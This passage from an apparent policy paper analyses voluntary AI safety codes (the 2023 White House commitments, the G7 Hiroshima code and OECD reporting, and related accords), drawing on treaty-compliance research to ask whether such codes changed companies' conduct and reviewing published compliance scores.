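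Companies do not pay the public institutes that test their models. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points to developers' partnerships with two of these, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the British AI Security Institute, as foundations for federal law. Each institute is part of its government, which can direct it like any other agency, but it depends on companies for access to unreleased models.

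Good evaluators are also scarce. Abbott and colleagues point out in the 2015 article that a shortage of third parties weakens delegation even more than orchestration, because a governor can't credibly threaten to replace an agent when nobody else can do the work. Officials who turned to outsiders because they lacked expertise may also struggle to judge an evaluator's motives.

### How researchers have classified the codes

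Research on AI governance has made little use of orchestration theory, and there appears to be no published study that sorts these codes into its four modes. *Foundations for the Future* (2021), on building institutions for AI, lists the 2015 book on orchestration in its bibliography. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) and *Governing Through the Cloud* cite the related regulator-intermediary-target model. *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* (Wallach and Marchant, 2018), which predates the codes, may contain the proposal closest to orchestration. It recommends "governance coordinating committees" to coordinate the oversight of technologies that develop faster than the law.

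Other researchers treat the codes as self-regulation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements, ranging from software that advises American judges on sentencing to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, and classifies the commitments as self-governance. Rost remarks that they are voluntary because the companies designed them that way. The comparison relies on one analyst's ratings, as Rost acknowledges, but *Beyond Training* uses the same label.

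One classification that Natorski reviews has six categories, including industry self-governance, standards and international agreements. Another sorts initiatives partly by whether their origin is public or private. The White House commitments are hard to place in either, because the White House published them but the companies made the promises. The four modes avoid this difficulty because they classify a code by who acts on whom, regardless of who wrote it. They can't show whether the government changed anything, and a code whose content fits self-regulation may still be collaboration if officials persuaded companies to accept it.

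### What each mode predicts

The label matters because each mode tends to fail differently and calls for a different remedy. A governor can monitor or dismiss an unwilling agent, and can offer money, information or public backing to a willing but weak intermediary.

In collaboration, the government faces an unwilling party, as it does in delegation, and, as in orchestration, it has no contract to cancel. A developer that has promised to hold back a dangerous model can do so, but it may no longer want to when a competitor is about to release one. Support is therefore of limited help. A government that mistakes collaboration for orchestration may keep offering guidance and praise to a company whose incentives are the problem. This gives the company prestige but may not change its conduct.

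The modes also suggest which problems to look for. The OECD might lack the staff or information to recognise an empty report. An auditor paid by the company it audits might be reluctant to deliver bad news. A company that answers only to itself is most likely to break the promises that have become expensive to keep.

The table classifies each code mainly by its promises about developers' own models. Some entries could change. For example, the 2026 accord would move towards orchestration or delegation if the White House selected the auditors or gave them official backing.

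| Code | Governor | Intermediary | Target | Mode that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | White House | None for most promises; developers where the promise concerns users | Developers; in some cases deployers and users | Collaboration, with some orchestration of developers |
| Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 | G7 | None at first | Organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI | Collaboration |
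| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | United Kingdom and South Korea | None that the governments enlisted; companies may invite outside evaluators | Developers | Collaboration |
| Chinese safety commitments, December 2024 | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so far as it directed the alliance | AI Industry Alliance of China | Seventeen companies | Between orchestration and delegation |
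| Hiroshima reporting framework, 2025 | G7 | OECD | Companies that volunteer to report | Orchestration |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 2026 | White House | An external auditor, if it is independent of the company | Six companies | Collaboration, unless the government gains a say over the auditors |

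## What would show that a code changed a company's conduct?

A company that keeps every promise in a voluntary code may have changed its conduct a great deal or not at all. Political scientists faced the same problem with treaties. By the early 1990s, several scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties, although hardly anyone punishes those that don't. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, weak administration and events beyond a government's control, and concluded that help and discussion work better than sanctions.

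Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but not the conclusion. States choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Downs and colleagues compare the scholars to a school board member who wants to cut music funding. She finds that orchestras in a district that cut rehearsals by 75% make as few mistakes at concerts as those in a district that didn't, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces.

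Downs and colleagues judge how demanding a treaty is by its "depth of cooperation", the extent to which it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe this directly, so they suggest estimating it from states' conduct at the time of signing or from the trend beforehand. By this measure, several treaties with high compliance were shallow. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers when the Americans were building none, and it let the Soviets finish those they had started. Most of the cuts in the gases covered by the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, came before states ratified it.

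A simple model of trade suggests why unenforced treaties tend to require little change. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each can gain for a while by cheating on an agreement to lower them. If the agreement cuts tariffs by 5%, the threat of suspending it for two periods deters cheating. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, and even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. If the same logic applies to AI companies, near-perfect compliance with a code that nobody enforces suggests that the companies had little reason to break it.

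The argument applies only where the parties are tempted to cheat, and Downs and colleagues acknowledge they can't easily establish how often this happens. They also concede that some arms treaties from the end of the Cold War required large cuts with little enforcement, though they suspect the collapse of the Soviet system explains much of this.

### Do promises constrain companies or select willing ones?

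In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments abroad for ordinary transactions such as imports. Simmons found that countries that had accepted it were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than countries that had not, in otherwise similar conditions. She argued that a government puts its reputation at stake by accepting.

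Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the IMF usually urges countries to sign once they have removed most of their restrictions. Comparing signatories with other countries is then like testing a drug by letting people choose whether to take it, because any difference in health might come from the drug or from whatever made people want it. In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed.

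Von Stein then used a statistical model that allows for hidden traits, such as a government's commitment to open markets, that could lead it both to sign and to comply. In the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, signing still made it 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. After that, the effect almost disappeared. On this evidence, the treaty mainly screened for countries that would have complied anyway.

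Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. A government that plans to sign may lift restrictions early to make sure it can comply, so the improvement before signing could be an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had thought this unlikely because countries behaved best in the year they signed and somewhat worse soon afterwards, which is hard to explain if they were trying to build a reputation. Simmons and Hopkins argued, though, that a promise matters most when circumstances change and breaking it becomes tempting.

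They also argued that most of the gap between the two estimates came from other modelling choices, such as how each model handled the time since a country's last restriction. They matched signatories with non-signatories that had the same average record of restrictions over four years and similar economies and trade policies. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

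The exchange didn't settle how much the treaty constrained the countries that signed it. Matching can account only for traits that researchers measure, as Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge, while von Stein's model depends on assumptions about hidden traits that nobody can check. Both sides agree that signatories differed from other countries before they signed. AI companies that sign voluntary codes probably also differ beforehand from those that don't, and researchers have far fewer companies than countries to compare.

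Screening can still be useful. If joining is difficult, outsiders can use signatures to judge which governments are likely to behave well. The IMF made joining difficult by generally expecting countries to lift their restrictions first. AI companies could sign the Seoul commitments before they had published a safety framework, so outsiders could learn less from their signatures.

### Measuring additionality

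Additionality is the part of a company's conduct that would not have occurred without the code. It differs from depth, which concerns what the text requires, so a strict code that every signatory ignores has depth but no additionality.

Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* describes three possible baselines for judging a programme. The easiest to use is conduct in an earlier year. A better one, used to measure additionality, is what would have happened without the programme. The most demanding is what a different policy, such as regulation, would have achieved.

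The choice of baseline and comparison group can greatly change the result. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by the end of 1992 and by 50% by the end of 1995. Releases fell by 55%, and the agency presented the programme, called 33/50, as a success. But it measured the fall from 1988, and excluding cuts made before the programme began lowers the figure to 40%. Counting only companies that joined lowers it to 27%, and counting only their cuts beyond those of non-participants leaves 9%. Even that 9% may include cuts that participants would have made anyway, because the heaviest polluters were the most likely to join and probably faced the most public pressure.

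Later estimates vary even more. A feature in the magazine Resources (2007) compared environmental programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan and found effects from zero to 28%, with 33/50 at the top. It also mentioned a newer study that left out two chemicals already covered by the Montreal Protocol and found that companies that joined 33/50 ended up with higher emissions. The programmes for energy use and greenhouse gases typically had effects of about 5%.

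Suppose an AI company already meets 12 of the 20 promises in a code when it signs. A year later it meets 14. A similar company doesn't sign the code.

| Invented figures | Company that signs | Similar company that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Promises met before | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Promises met a year later | 14 of 20 (70%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Open promises newly met | 2 of 8 (25%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |

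The signatory's 70% compliance includes promises it already met before signing. Of the 8 it had not met by then, it has since met 2, or 25%. The other company met 1 of 8, or 12.5%, without signing anything, so the estimated effect of the code is 25 − 12.5 = 12.5 percentage points. With so few promises, the estimate would have been zero if the non-signatory had met just one more. The calculation also assumes that both companies would have improved at the same rate without the code.

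Compliance scores alone can't show how much a code changed a company's conduct. Wang and colleagues, who scored the White House signatories on their public record up to the end of 2024, had no matching scores from before the companies signed. They recommend that companies disclose whether they acted differently than they would have otherwise. Such disclosures would help, but a company's own account needs checking. Harrison points out that companies hoping to avoid regulation have a reason to persuade officials that they would behave well without it. A company that wants credit for joining a code has a reason to say that the code changed its conduct.

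### What can distort the estimate

Companies may act early because they expect a code. Suppose the signatory adopted 3 of its 12 existing practices while officials were still discussing the text, and would not have adopted them otherwise. Without those 3, it had already met 9 promises at the start and went on to meet 5 of the remaining 11, or 45% instead of 25%. The baseline should therefore be the company's conduct before it learned of the plan for a code. Outsiders may not know when that was, and a company that was going to adopt the practices anyway would leave much the same record.

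Non-signatories may also copy signatories. If the second company adopted its one new practice after reading about it in the signatory's published policy, subtracting that practice understates the code's effect by half. Lyon and Maxwell (2007), in *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered*, argue that public programmes can work by spreading cost-effective techniques, and that the information is likely to reach companies outside the programmes. As a result, participants in even a successful programme may perform no better than non-participants after its early phases. Zhou, Bi and Segerson (2020), in *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects*, warn that standard evaluation methods give inaccurate results when a programme affects non-participants.

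A code may also stop a company from backsliding without producing any visible change. Suppose competition leads the non-signatory to abandon some promises it used to meet, while the signatory keeps all of its own. If the signatory then meets 14 of 20 promises and the other company meets 10, the gap is 20 percentage points, although the signatory seems to have done little. A count of newly met promises would miss most of this effect.

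A shared code can help companies coordinate on something each of them already wanted. Several developers may be willing to label AI-made images if the others use the same method. Agreeing on a method changes their conduct, so it counts as additionality. Whether they needed a government to bring them together is a separate question. Such promises are also easy to keep, since a company gains little by leaving a standard that everyone else uses. Keeping them is weak evidence that companies would keep costly promises, such as holding back a profitable model.

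### Four tests for the AI codes

The AI codes have too few signatories, and too few comparable companies outside them, for a reliable statistical estimate. Dated documents and the sequence of events can still give some idea of how much a code changed. Four questions are useful:

1. Did the text go beyond the companies' earlier practice?
2. Did laggards move after signing?
3. Did companies do costly things that they had resisted?
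4. Did the promises survive when keeping them became expensive or the government lost interest?

Each promise has to be compared with each company's earlier practice, because a clause that describes routine work at one developer may require a new department at another. All companies should have the same baseline date. In a Canadian programme on toxic chemicals, each facility could choose its own starting year, as far back as six years before the launch. Participants reported a 67% cut by the end of 1998, but Harrison calculates that they had made about half of that cut before the programme existed. Vague promises make the comparison harder, since a company can usually point to something it was already doing that fits the words. A code that adds nothing to earlier practice can still prevent backsliding or help companies coordinate.

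Laggards are informative because they have the most to change. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first White House signatories scored higher than later ones because their business practices already fitted the commitments better. A high score for a company that was already ahead is therefore weak evidence that the code changed its conduct. The evidence is stronger if a company with no relevant policy adopts one soon after signing, especially if the policy follows the code's wording or meets its deadline. But laggards often catch up anyway as they grow, hire specialists and attract more scrutiny, so the best comparison is with laggards that didn't sign.

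Evidence is stronger still when the company gave something up to follow the code, such as by delaying a release, buying an expensive security upgrade or disclosing something embarrassing. Records that the company lobbied against a similar rule or objected to a draft help to show that it wasn't already planning the change. Researchers still have to rule out other causes, particularly laws that took effect at the same time. In the American programme on toxic chemicals, for example, two substances covered by the Montreal Protocol accounted for 27% of the cuts between 1990 and 1995.

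The last test separates lasting effects from temporary ones. A promise that a company keeps only while it is easy to keep hasn't constrained the company. If the company still keeps it after that becomes much harder, the promise probably has constrained it, unless customers or the law now require the same conduct. A promise that lapses when a government loses interest may have had a real effect until then because officials were paying attention. In the treaty research, Warren and co-authors found that shifts in the party politics of a country's executive, to the left or to the right, affect whether the country complies with commitments such as Article VIII. A company's priorities can shift in a similar way when it gets new leaders or investors. The White House commitments have already outlasted the administration that obtained them, so researchers can compare what companies did before and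 after January 2025.

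## What did the 2023 White House commitments change?

The White House put its commitments together in less than three months. President Biden met four company heads in May 2023, then AI experts and researchers in San Francisco in June. Vice President Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July. On 21 July, Biden received executives from seven companies, who are named in *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023). Anthropic, Inflection and Amazon's cloud division sent their chief executives, OpenAI and Microsoft their presidents, and Google and Meta their heads of global affairs.

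It is less clear who wrote the text. The announcements don't name the negotiators, and without published drafts, outsiders can't tell which clauses came from officials and which from the companies. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* opens with the same wording as the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The two sides had evidently agreed on one text, but that doesn't show who drafted it.

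In September the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, convened a second, smaller event with Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. These companies were more varied than the first seven. Nvidia is best known for chips, Palantir for data analysis software and Scale AI for preparing training data. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) acknowledges that companies' responsibilities depend on their role in developing AI, but it lists essentially the same eight promises for all of them. Apple joined in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence.

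### The eight promises and earlier practice

The first promise was to test models by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. Companies agreed to use independent experts for every major release and to pay significant attention to five kinds of risk: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; models' use of tools and other systems; self-replication; and harms to society such as bias. An outsider can check whether a company reports tests in each area. But the text sets no minimum amount of testing and doesn't require a company to hold back a model that does badly.

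OpenAI was already doing much of this. Before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, outside testers examined the model for four of the five areas of risk in the White House text: help with weapons, cyber risk, tool use and self-replication. OpenAI described these tests in an update for the British AI safety summit that November. It had signed the commitments by then, so it may have chosen its categories to match, but the tests took place before it signed.

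Three other promises were also fairly specific:

- **Protecting model weights.** Companies promised to limit access to staff who need it, store the weights securely and run a programme to detect insider threats. Outsiders can rarely verify such measures, because publishing the details could help a thief.
- **Rewarding people who report flaws.** Companies could set up bounties, contests or prizes, or add AI to their existing bug bounty programmes. The second option shows that the drafters expected some companies to have such programmes already.
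- **Reporting publicly on models.** Reports had to cover capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety tests and effects on society. This is the only one of the eight promises that required companies to publish what they had done. OpenAI had released a document of this kind with GPT-4.

The promise to mark AI-made audio and images specified what companies would build but set no deadline. It covered only systems that a company introduced after developing a marking method, so a company could take as long as it liked to develop one. Some of the work was also well under way by 2023. In 2021, Adobe and Microsoft had helped found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which sets a technical standard for recording where an image came from.

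The remaining promises were so vague that a large technology company could hardly avoid doing something that fit them. Companies would "work toward" sharing information about risks, although their promise to join a forum for this purpose was easy to check. They would "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. They would also support AI research on problems such as climate change and cancer, train students and workers, and help citizens understand the technology.

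### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the text's wording, with two to seven indicators per promise. They scored all sixteen companies on every indicator, using only what each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they scored the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Microsoft's Phi-4.

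Wang and colleagues read company documents for evidence and used an AI search service to find more. Two of them then scored every indicator independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%. They call this substantial agreement, but two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. The whole team settled the other 117 decisions. They attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments, which often made it unclear what a promise required of a particular company.

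The average company scored 53%. No company met all 30 indicators, and OpenAI came closest with 25.

| Signed | Company scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
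| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

One indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is equivalent to a single scoring decision. The paper also gives two different scores for some companies. Palantir and Scale AI both have 37% in the text, but in the detailed results Palantir has 47% and Scale AI has 40%. The published averages match the detailed results.

The first group scored higher largely because it included the six members of the industry's Frontier Model Forum. Those six averaged 74%. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the Forum, scored about as low as the weakest companies in the second group. So if we already know whether a company belongs to the Forum, knowing that it signed early adds little information about its score.

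Scores also varied widely between promises.

| Promise | Average score | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they tested for all the listed risks |
| Share information about risks | 53% | All sixteen joined a suitable forum, but only Anthropic and OpenAI shared non-public information with the government |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | The figure depends on how Palantir counts |
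| Reward people who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% | Eight companies passed by default because their flagship models produce neither |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All sixteen described what their models can do |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Address society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |

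The two sets of figures for model weights differ in how they score Palantir. Palantir does not appear to develop frontier models, so the detailed results give it full marks by default, which produces an average of 23%, with ten companies at zero. The better-known figures, an average of 17% with eleven companies at zero, score Palantir as zero. Without Palantir, the average for the other fifteen companies is 18%. By any of these counts, protecting weights was the promise with the least public evidence. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did best, each meeting two of the three indicators.

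Default marks also raise other scores. Palantir earned half of its 14 points from promises that did not apply to it. Without the promise on marking AI-made content, the first group's average falls to 64% and the second group's to 37%, which widens the gap between them.

### What the scores can show

The scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that kept a promise privately got no credit for it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the promise on public reporting required disclosure. The eleven companies that scored zero on protecting weights may therefore still have guarded their models. Meta, for example, said it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it was doing so. Wang and colleagues argue that companies could probably disclose more without helping thieves, since at least one company met every indicator on protecting weights.

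Some of the scoring was strict. Salesforce reported 19 internal and two external red-teaming exercises but scored zero for testing because it didn't describe what the exercises covered or how they worked. Stability AI lost the point for internal testing because it hadn't distinguished its own testers from outside ones.

The rubric also treats the two ways of rewarding people who report flaws as separate requirements, although the White House offered them as alternatives. Google extended its existing bounty programme to AI but got half marks because it had not created a new one. Inflection created a new programme and lost a point because it had no existing one to extend. If either option were enough, eight of the sixteen companies would count as having kept the promise in full, and the average score would rise from 34% to 50%.

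In other cases Wang and colleagues scored generously, giving credit for any constructive step even when the company was doing something contradictory elsewhere. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers had to choose a standard because the White House had not defined one, and they came to doubt that such broad promises mean much.

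The two groups had different resources and businesses. Google and Microsoft can afford large teams to write safety reports, while Cohere and Stability AI are much smaller. Money can't be the whole explanation, because Nvidia scored 50% and Apple came last, although Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date. The eight companies that signed in September 2023 had more than fifteen months, nearly as long as the first seven, so the two-month head start explains little of the gap.

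The scores are least informative about change, since they have no earlier baseline and leave out companies that never signed, such as xAI and Mistral. Some of the conduct that received marks is older than the commitments. All of Meta's marks for addressing society's challenges are based on 2022 documents about a climate partnership with a university and free AI courses. Salesforce's mark for protecting children is based on a 2019 document. The automated search looked for anything a company had done "since the beginning of 2023", more than six months before the first companies signed and a year and a half before Apple did.

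### Did companies do anything new?

The first of the four tests for additionality is whether the text went beyond what companies already did. It hardly did for OpenAI's testing of language models. The clearest link between the commitments and a specific safety test involves DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI says it tested whether the model would supply visual information useful for making weapons, and describes this as "within the scope of our voluntary commitments". The company had already run similar tests on GPT-4, so the commitments may have helped extend an existing practice to images, though the evidence is OpenAI's own account.

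Companies that had done less had to change more to meet the commitments, so the second test, whether these laggards changed, is more informative. The results for outside testing can't show that signing changed what companies did. Four of the eight companies in the second group (Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI) earned the point for it, all by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in August 2023 at which volunteers attacked several companies' models. These companies signed a month later, although some of them may already have expected to be asked to sign.

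Bug bounties are better evidence of change. After signing, Google extended its programme to attacks on generative AI, and Microsoft opened one for its AI products. Adobe added its image generator Firefly to its bounty, and Anthropic started rewarding people who found ways around its safeguards. These steps closely follow the wording of the promise and came within about a year and a half of it. But the companies were launching AI products that needed security testing anyway, and half of the signatories still had no such step to report by the end of 2024. The commitments may have brought some of these programmes forward without being the only reason for them.

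Joint bodies also grew. Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum ten months after promising to join or create such a forum. All sixteen signatories joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that did not exist when the first companies signed. Joining the consortium required little of them, and Wang and colleagues found no evidence that members used it to share sensitive information about risks. The Forum was more clearly useful because it gave members a channel for information they wouldn't publish, but its founders had probably planned it anyway.

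On the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven companies what they had done about each promise. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Heikkilä found progress on testing and watermarking and more investment in safety research, but less progress on sharing information, reporting publicly and rewarding people who find flaws. Companies had made the most progress where they already had technical teams at work. That pattern fits a code that supported existing plans, but it would also appear if technical fixes were quicker to make.

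The third test is whether companies took burdensome steps they had resisted. The commitments left little room for such steps, because no clause required a company to delay or cancel a release. Serious protection of model weights would have been among the more expensive items, and it has the weakest public record. Giving the government access to models may also have been a burden. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models before and after release, which went further than the vague promise to "work toward" sharing information with governments. The other fourteen signatories had disclosed nothing comparable, so the commitments alone were evidently not enough to secure such access.

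Companies' own progress reports don't settle what the commitments changed. Eight of the sixteen companies had published some account of how they were keeping their promises, but Wang and colleagues disagreed with several of the claims. Meta, for instance, said it shared information by publishing details of its models, but the researchers counted this only as public reporting.

### After January 2025

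The fourth test is whether the promises survived once the government lost interest. Wang and colleagues note that the commitments "were not undone" when President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. However, the White House pages announcing them moved to an archive that nobody updates. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulation replaced them, but the text doesn't specify whether a European law or a single US state's law would be enough.

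Amazon was one of two companies that gave some indication of their position on the commitments within weeks of the change of administration. In February, the Brennan Center (2025), an American law and policy institute, published a response in which Amazon said it continued to invest in safety "in line with those commitments", including in red-teaming and in ways of tracing AI-made content. This confirms that Amazon hadn't renounced the commitments, but not that they influenced its spending.

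OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) covers the promises it had made at the summits in Bletchley and Seoul. OpenAI wrote it for the next summit, in Paris, so the focus on summits shows that the summit audience, rather than the White House, still expected a progress report. It doesn't show that OpenAI had dropped its White House promises. Anthropic kept a web page that matched its actions to all its commitments, including those to the White House, and Wang and colleagues recommended the format to other companies.

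Wang and colleagues mention no formal withdrawals. A company that lost interest had little reason to announce its withdrawal, since the White House had set no reporting schedule and nobody would notice a missing report. So it is largely unknown whether the signatories still keep the promises in 2026. In September 2026 five of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI) made new promises in the White House accord. This shows that they were still willing to sign such texts, but not whether they had kept the old one. The scores don't show this either, because the evidence behind them stops three weeks before Biden left office. Scoring the same companies again with the same rubric would show which practices they had kept, and adding a few companies that never signed would make it easier to tell whether the commitments were the reason.

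## What does reporting to the OECD under the G7 code achieve?

Unlike the White House, the G7 eventually set up a system for companies to report on how they follow its code. Its leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023, and on 30 October they published eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. In December they endorsed a wider package that included principles for everyone who designs, deploys or uses such systems. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call the package a promising sign of international alignment.

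The code turns the principles into eleven actions. Organisations should assess and reduce risks, watch for weaknesses and misuse after release, report publicly on what their systems can do, share information about incidents, and adopt policies for managing risk. They should also secure their systems, mark AI-generated content, research safety, apply AI to major social problems, help develop technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property. Most of these actions overlap with what seven American companies had promised the White House in July.

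No company had to sign the code, because the G7 addressed it to organisations in general, including universities and public bodies. The code therefore had no list of signatories, so outsiders couldn't tell which companies had accepted it, let alone which were following it.

### From a request to a questionnaire

At a meeting in Trento in March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers committed to monitoring how organisations applied the code. The G7's digital and technology working group then asked the OECD to develop a way to do this, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD designed a questionnaire with help from a task force of 17 organisations.

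Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, some of the largest AI developers, helped design the reporting framework, including the questions they would later answer. Their advice may have made the questions more practical, but it also gave them a chance to keep awkward ones out. Outsiders would need the early drafts and comments to see whether they did.

The OECD tested the questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries between 19 July and 6 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. The OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) reports that participants thought the questionnaire covered AI governance thoroughly and matched the code well.

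Reporting opened on 7 February 2025, with a first deadline of 15 April. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies that had committed to take part. Twelve had reports online by the end of April, and Amazon's followed on 31 October.

### How a company reports

A company can report if it is based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or another jurisdiction that has adopted the OECD's AI recommendation. The OECD defines "advanced AI systems" so broadly that many organizations besides frontier developers can report, including a preparatory school in South Korea that has done so twice.

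*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the original Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) questionnaire and the first 24 reports. The questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections.

| Section | What the company explains |
|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | How it finds and tests for risks |
| Risk management and information security | How it deals with weaknesses, privacy incidents and related risks |
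| Transparency reporting | What it publishes about its systems' abilities and limits |
| Governance and incident management | Its internal policies, its risk management and how it communicates about them |
| Content authentication | How it tells people that content is AI-generated |
| Safety research and investment | What research it conducts, funds or joins |
| Human and global interests | How it tries to spread the benefits of AI and help users understand it |

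Each company decides whether its report covers one model, all its work or a mixture, and reports have no page limit. The questionnaire invites explanations, but many questions ask only whether an organisation does something, not how. On privacy, for example, companies generally said they had policies but gave little detail about how they obscure personal information in training data.

In 2026 the OECD tested version 2.0 of its questionnaire and estimated that it would take about three to four hours to complete. Some companies probably spend much longer gathering information and getting approval, but such a short estimate suggests that companies are mainly describing practices they already have.

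The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* lists three checks: whether the company is based in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links. The company also has to attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD can ask for additional non-public information, but it doesn't assess the substance of the answers, so a report describing a safety test that the company never ran could still pass the three checks.

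The OECD publishes a company's report in full. If the company has also committed to the code, the OECD then lists its name and logo on its website under the "HAIP Brand". The OECD says that a listing is neither an endorsement nor proof of compliance. The listing gives companies a way to accept the code publicly, which they lacked in 2023.

The pilot rules required a new report at least every 12 months. They let the OECD delist a company that missed the deadline, ignored a request for a further submission, gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. Delisting is the closest the system has to a penalty. But the OECD doesn't check companies' answers, so it would probably learn of a false one only from a journalist, an employee or a competitor.

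### What companies wrote

Companies gave very different answers to the same questions. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked several sections as not applicable because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems. Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees, used its report to explain how it advises clients. A reader who compares the two reports learns more about what each company does than about which one manages risk better.

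Reports by frontier developers also vary. Anthropic submitted 10 pages, OpenAI 30 and Microsoft 60, according to Bogen and colleagues' appendix. But length is a poor measure of quality, since the South Korean school's report had 14 pages and TELUS Digital's had 43.

Bogen and colleagues found that developers of general-purpose models took two approaches. Some described their policies at length, relying on documents they had already published, but were vague about how the policies worked in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers with links to further information. As a result, companies with the most staff and public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail in their reports than smaller organisations. Linked pages can also change, making it hard to tell what a company claimed when it reported.

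Thirteen of the 24 organisations wrote about company-wide practices, ten combined these with material on specific models, and one focused on a single model. Most didn't clearly distinguish measures in use from those they were planning or piloting. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results that would show how well their safeguards worked. Readers can therefore learn that two companies test their models, but not which company's tests are stricter.

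### The OECD's analysis of the first round

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, analysed the first 20 submissions. They came from technology and telecommunications companies and from advisory, research and educational organisations. Five more organisations reported later in the year, bringing the 2025 total to 25.

Larger technology companies tended to focus on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Some developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that triggered extra safeguards. Companies selling to consumers commonly published information about their models, while those selling to businesses mainly disclosed it in contracts. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted technical methods such as watermarks, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*.

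When the OECD (2025) announced the analysis, it said that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The reports can't support such a strong claim because they show only what companies said they were doing, without independent checks or a comparison with earlier years. The companies had also volunteered to report, so they may have been more careful than those that did not.

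There is better evidence that reporting helped companies organise their work. Several participants said it clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Executives who have to sign off a public answer may notice a gap they had overlooked. But the OECD's summary gives no count of such cases, and better coordination doesn't necessarily make models safer.

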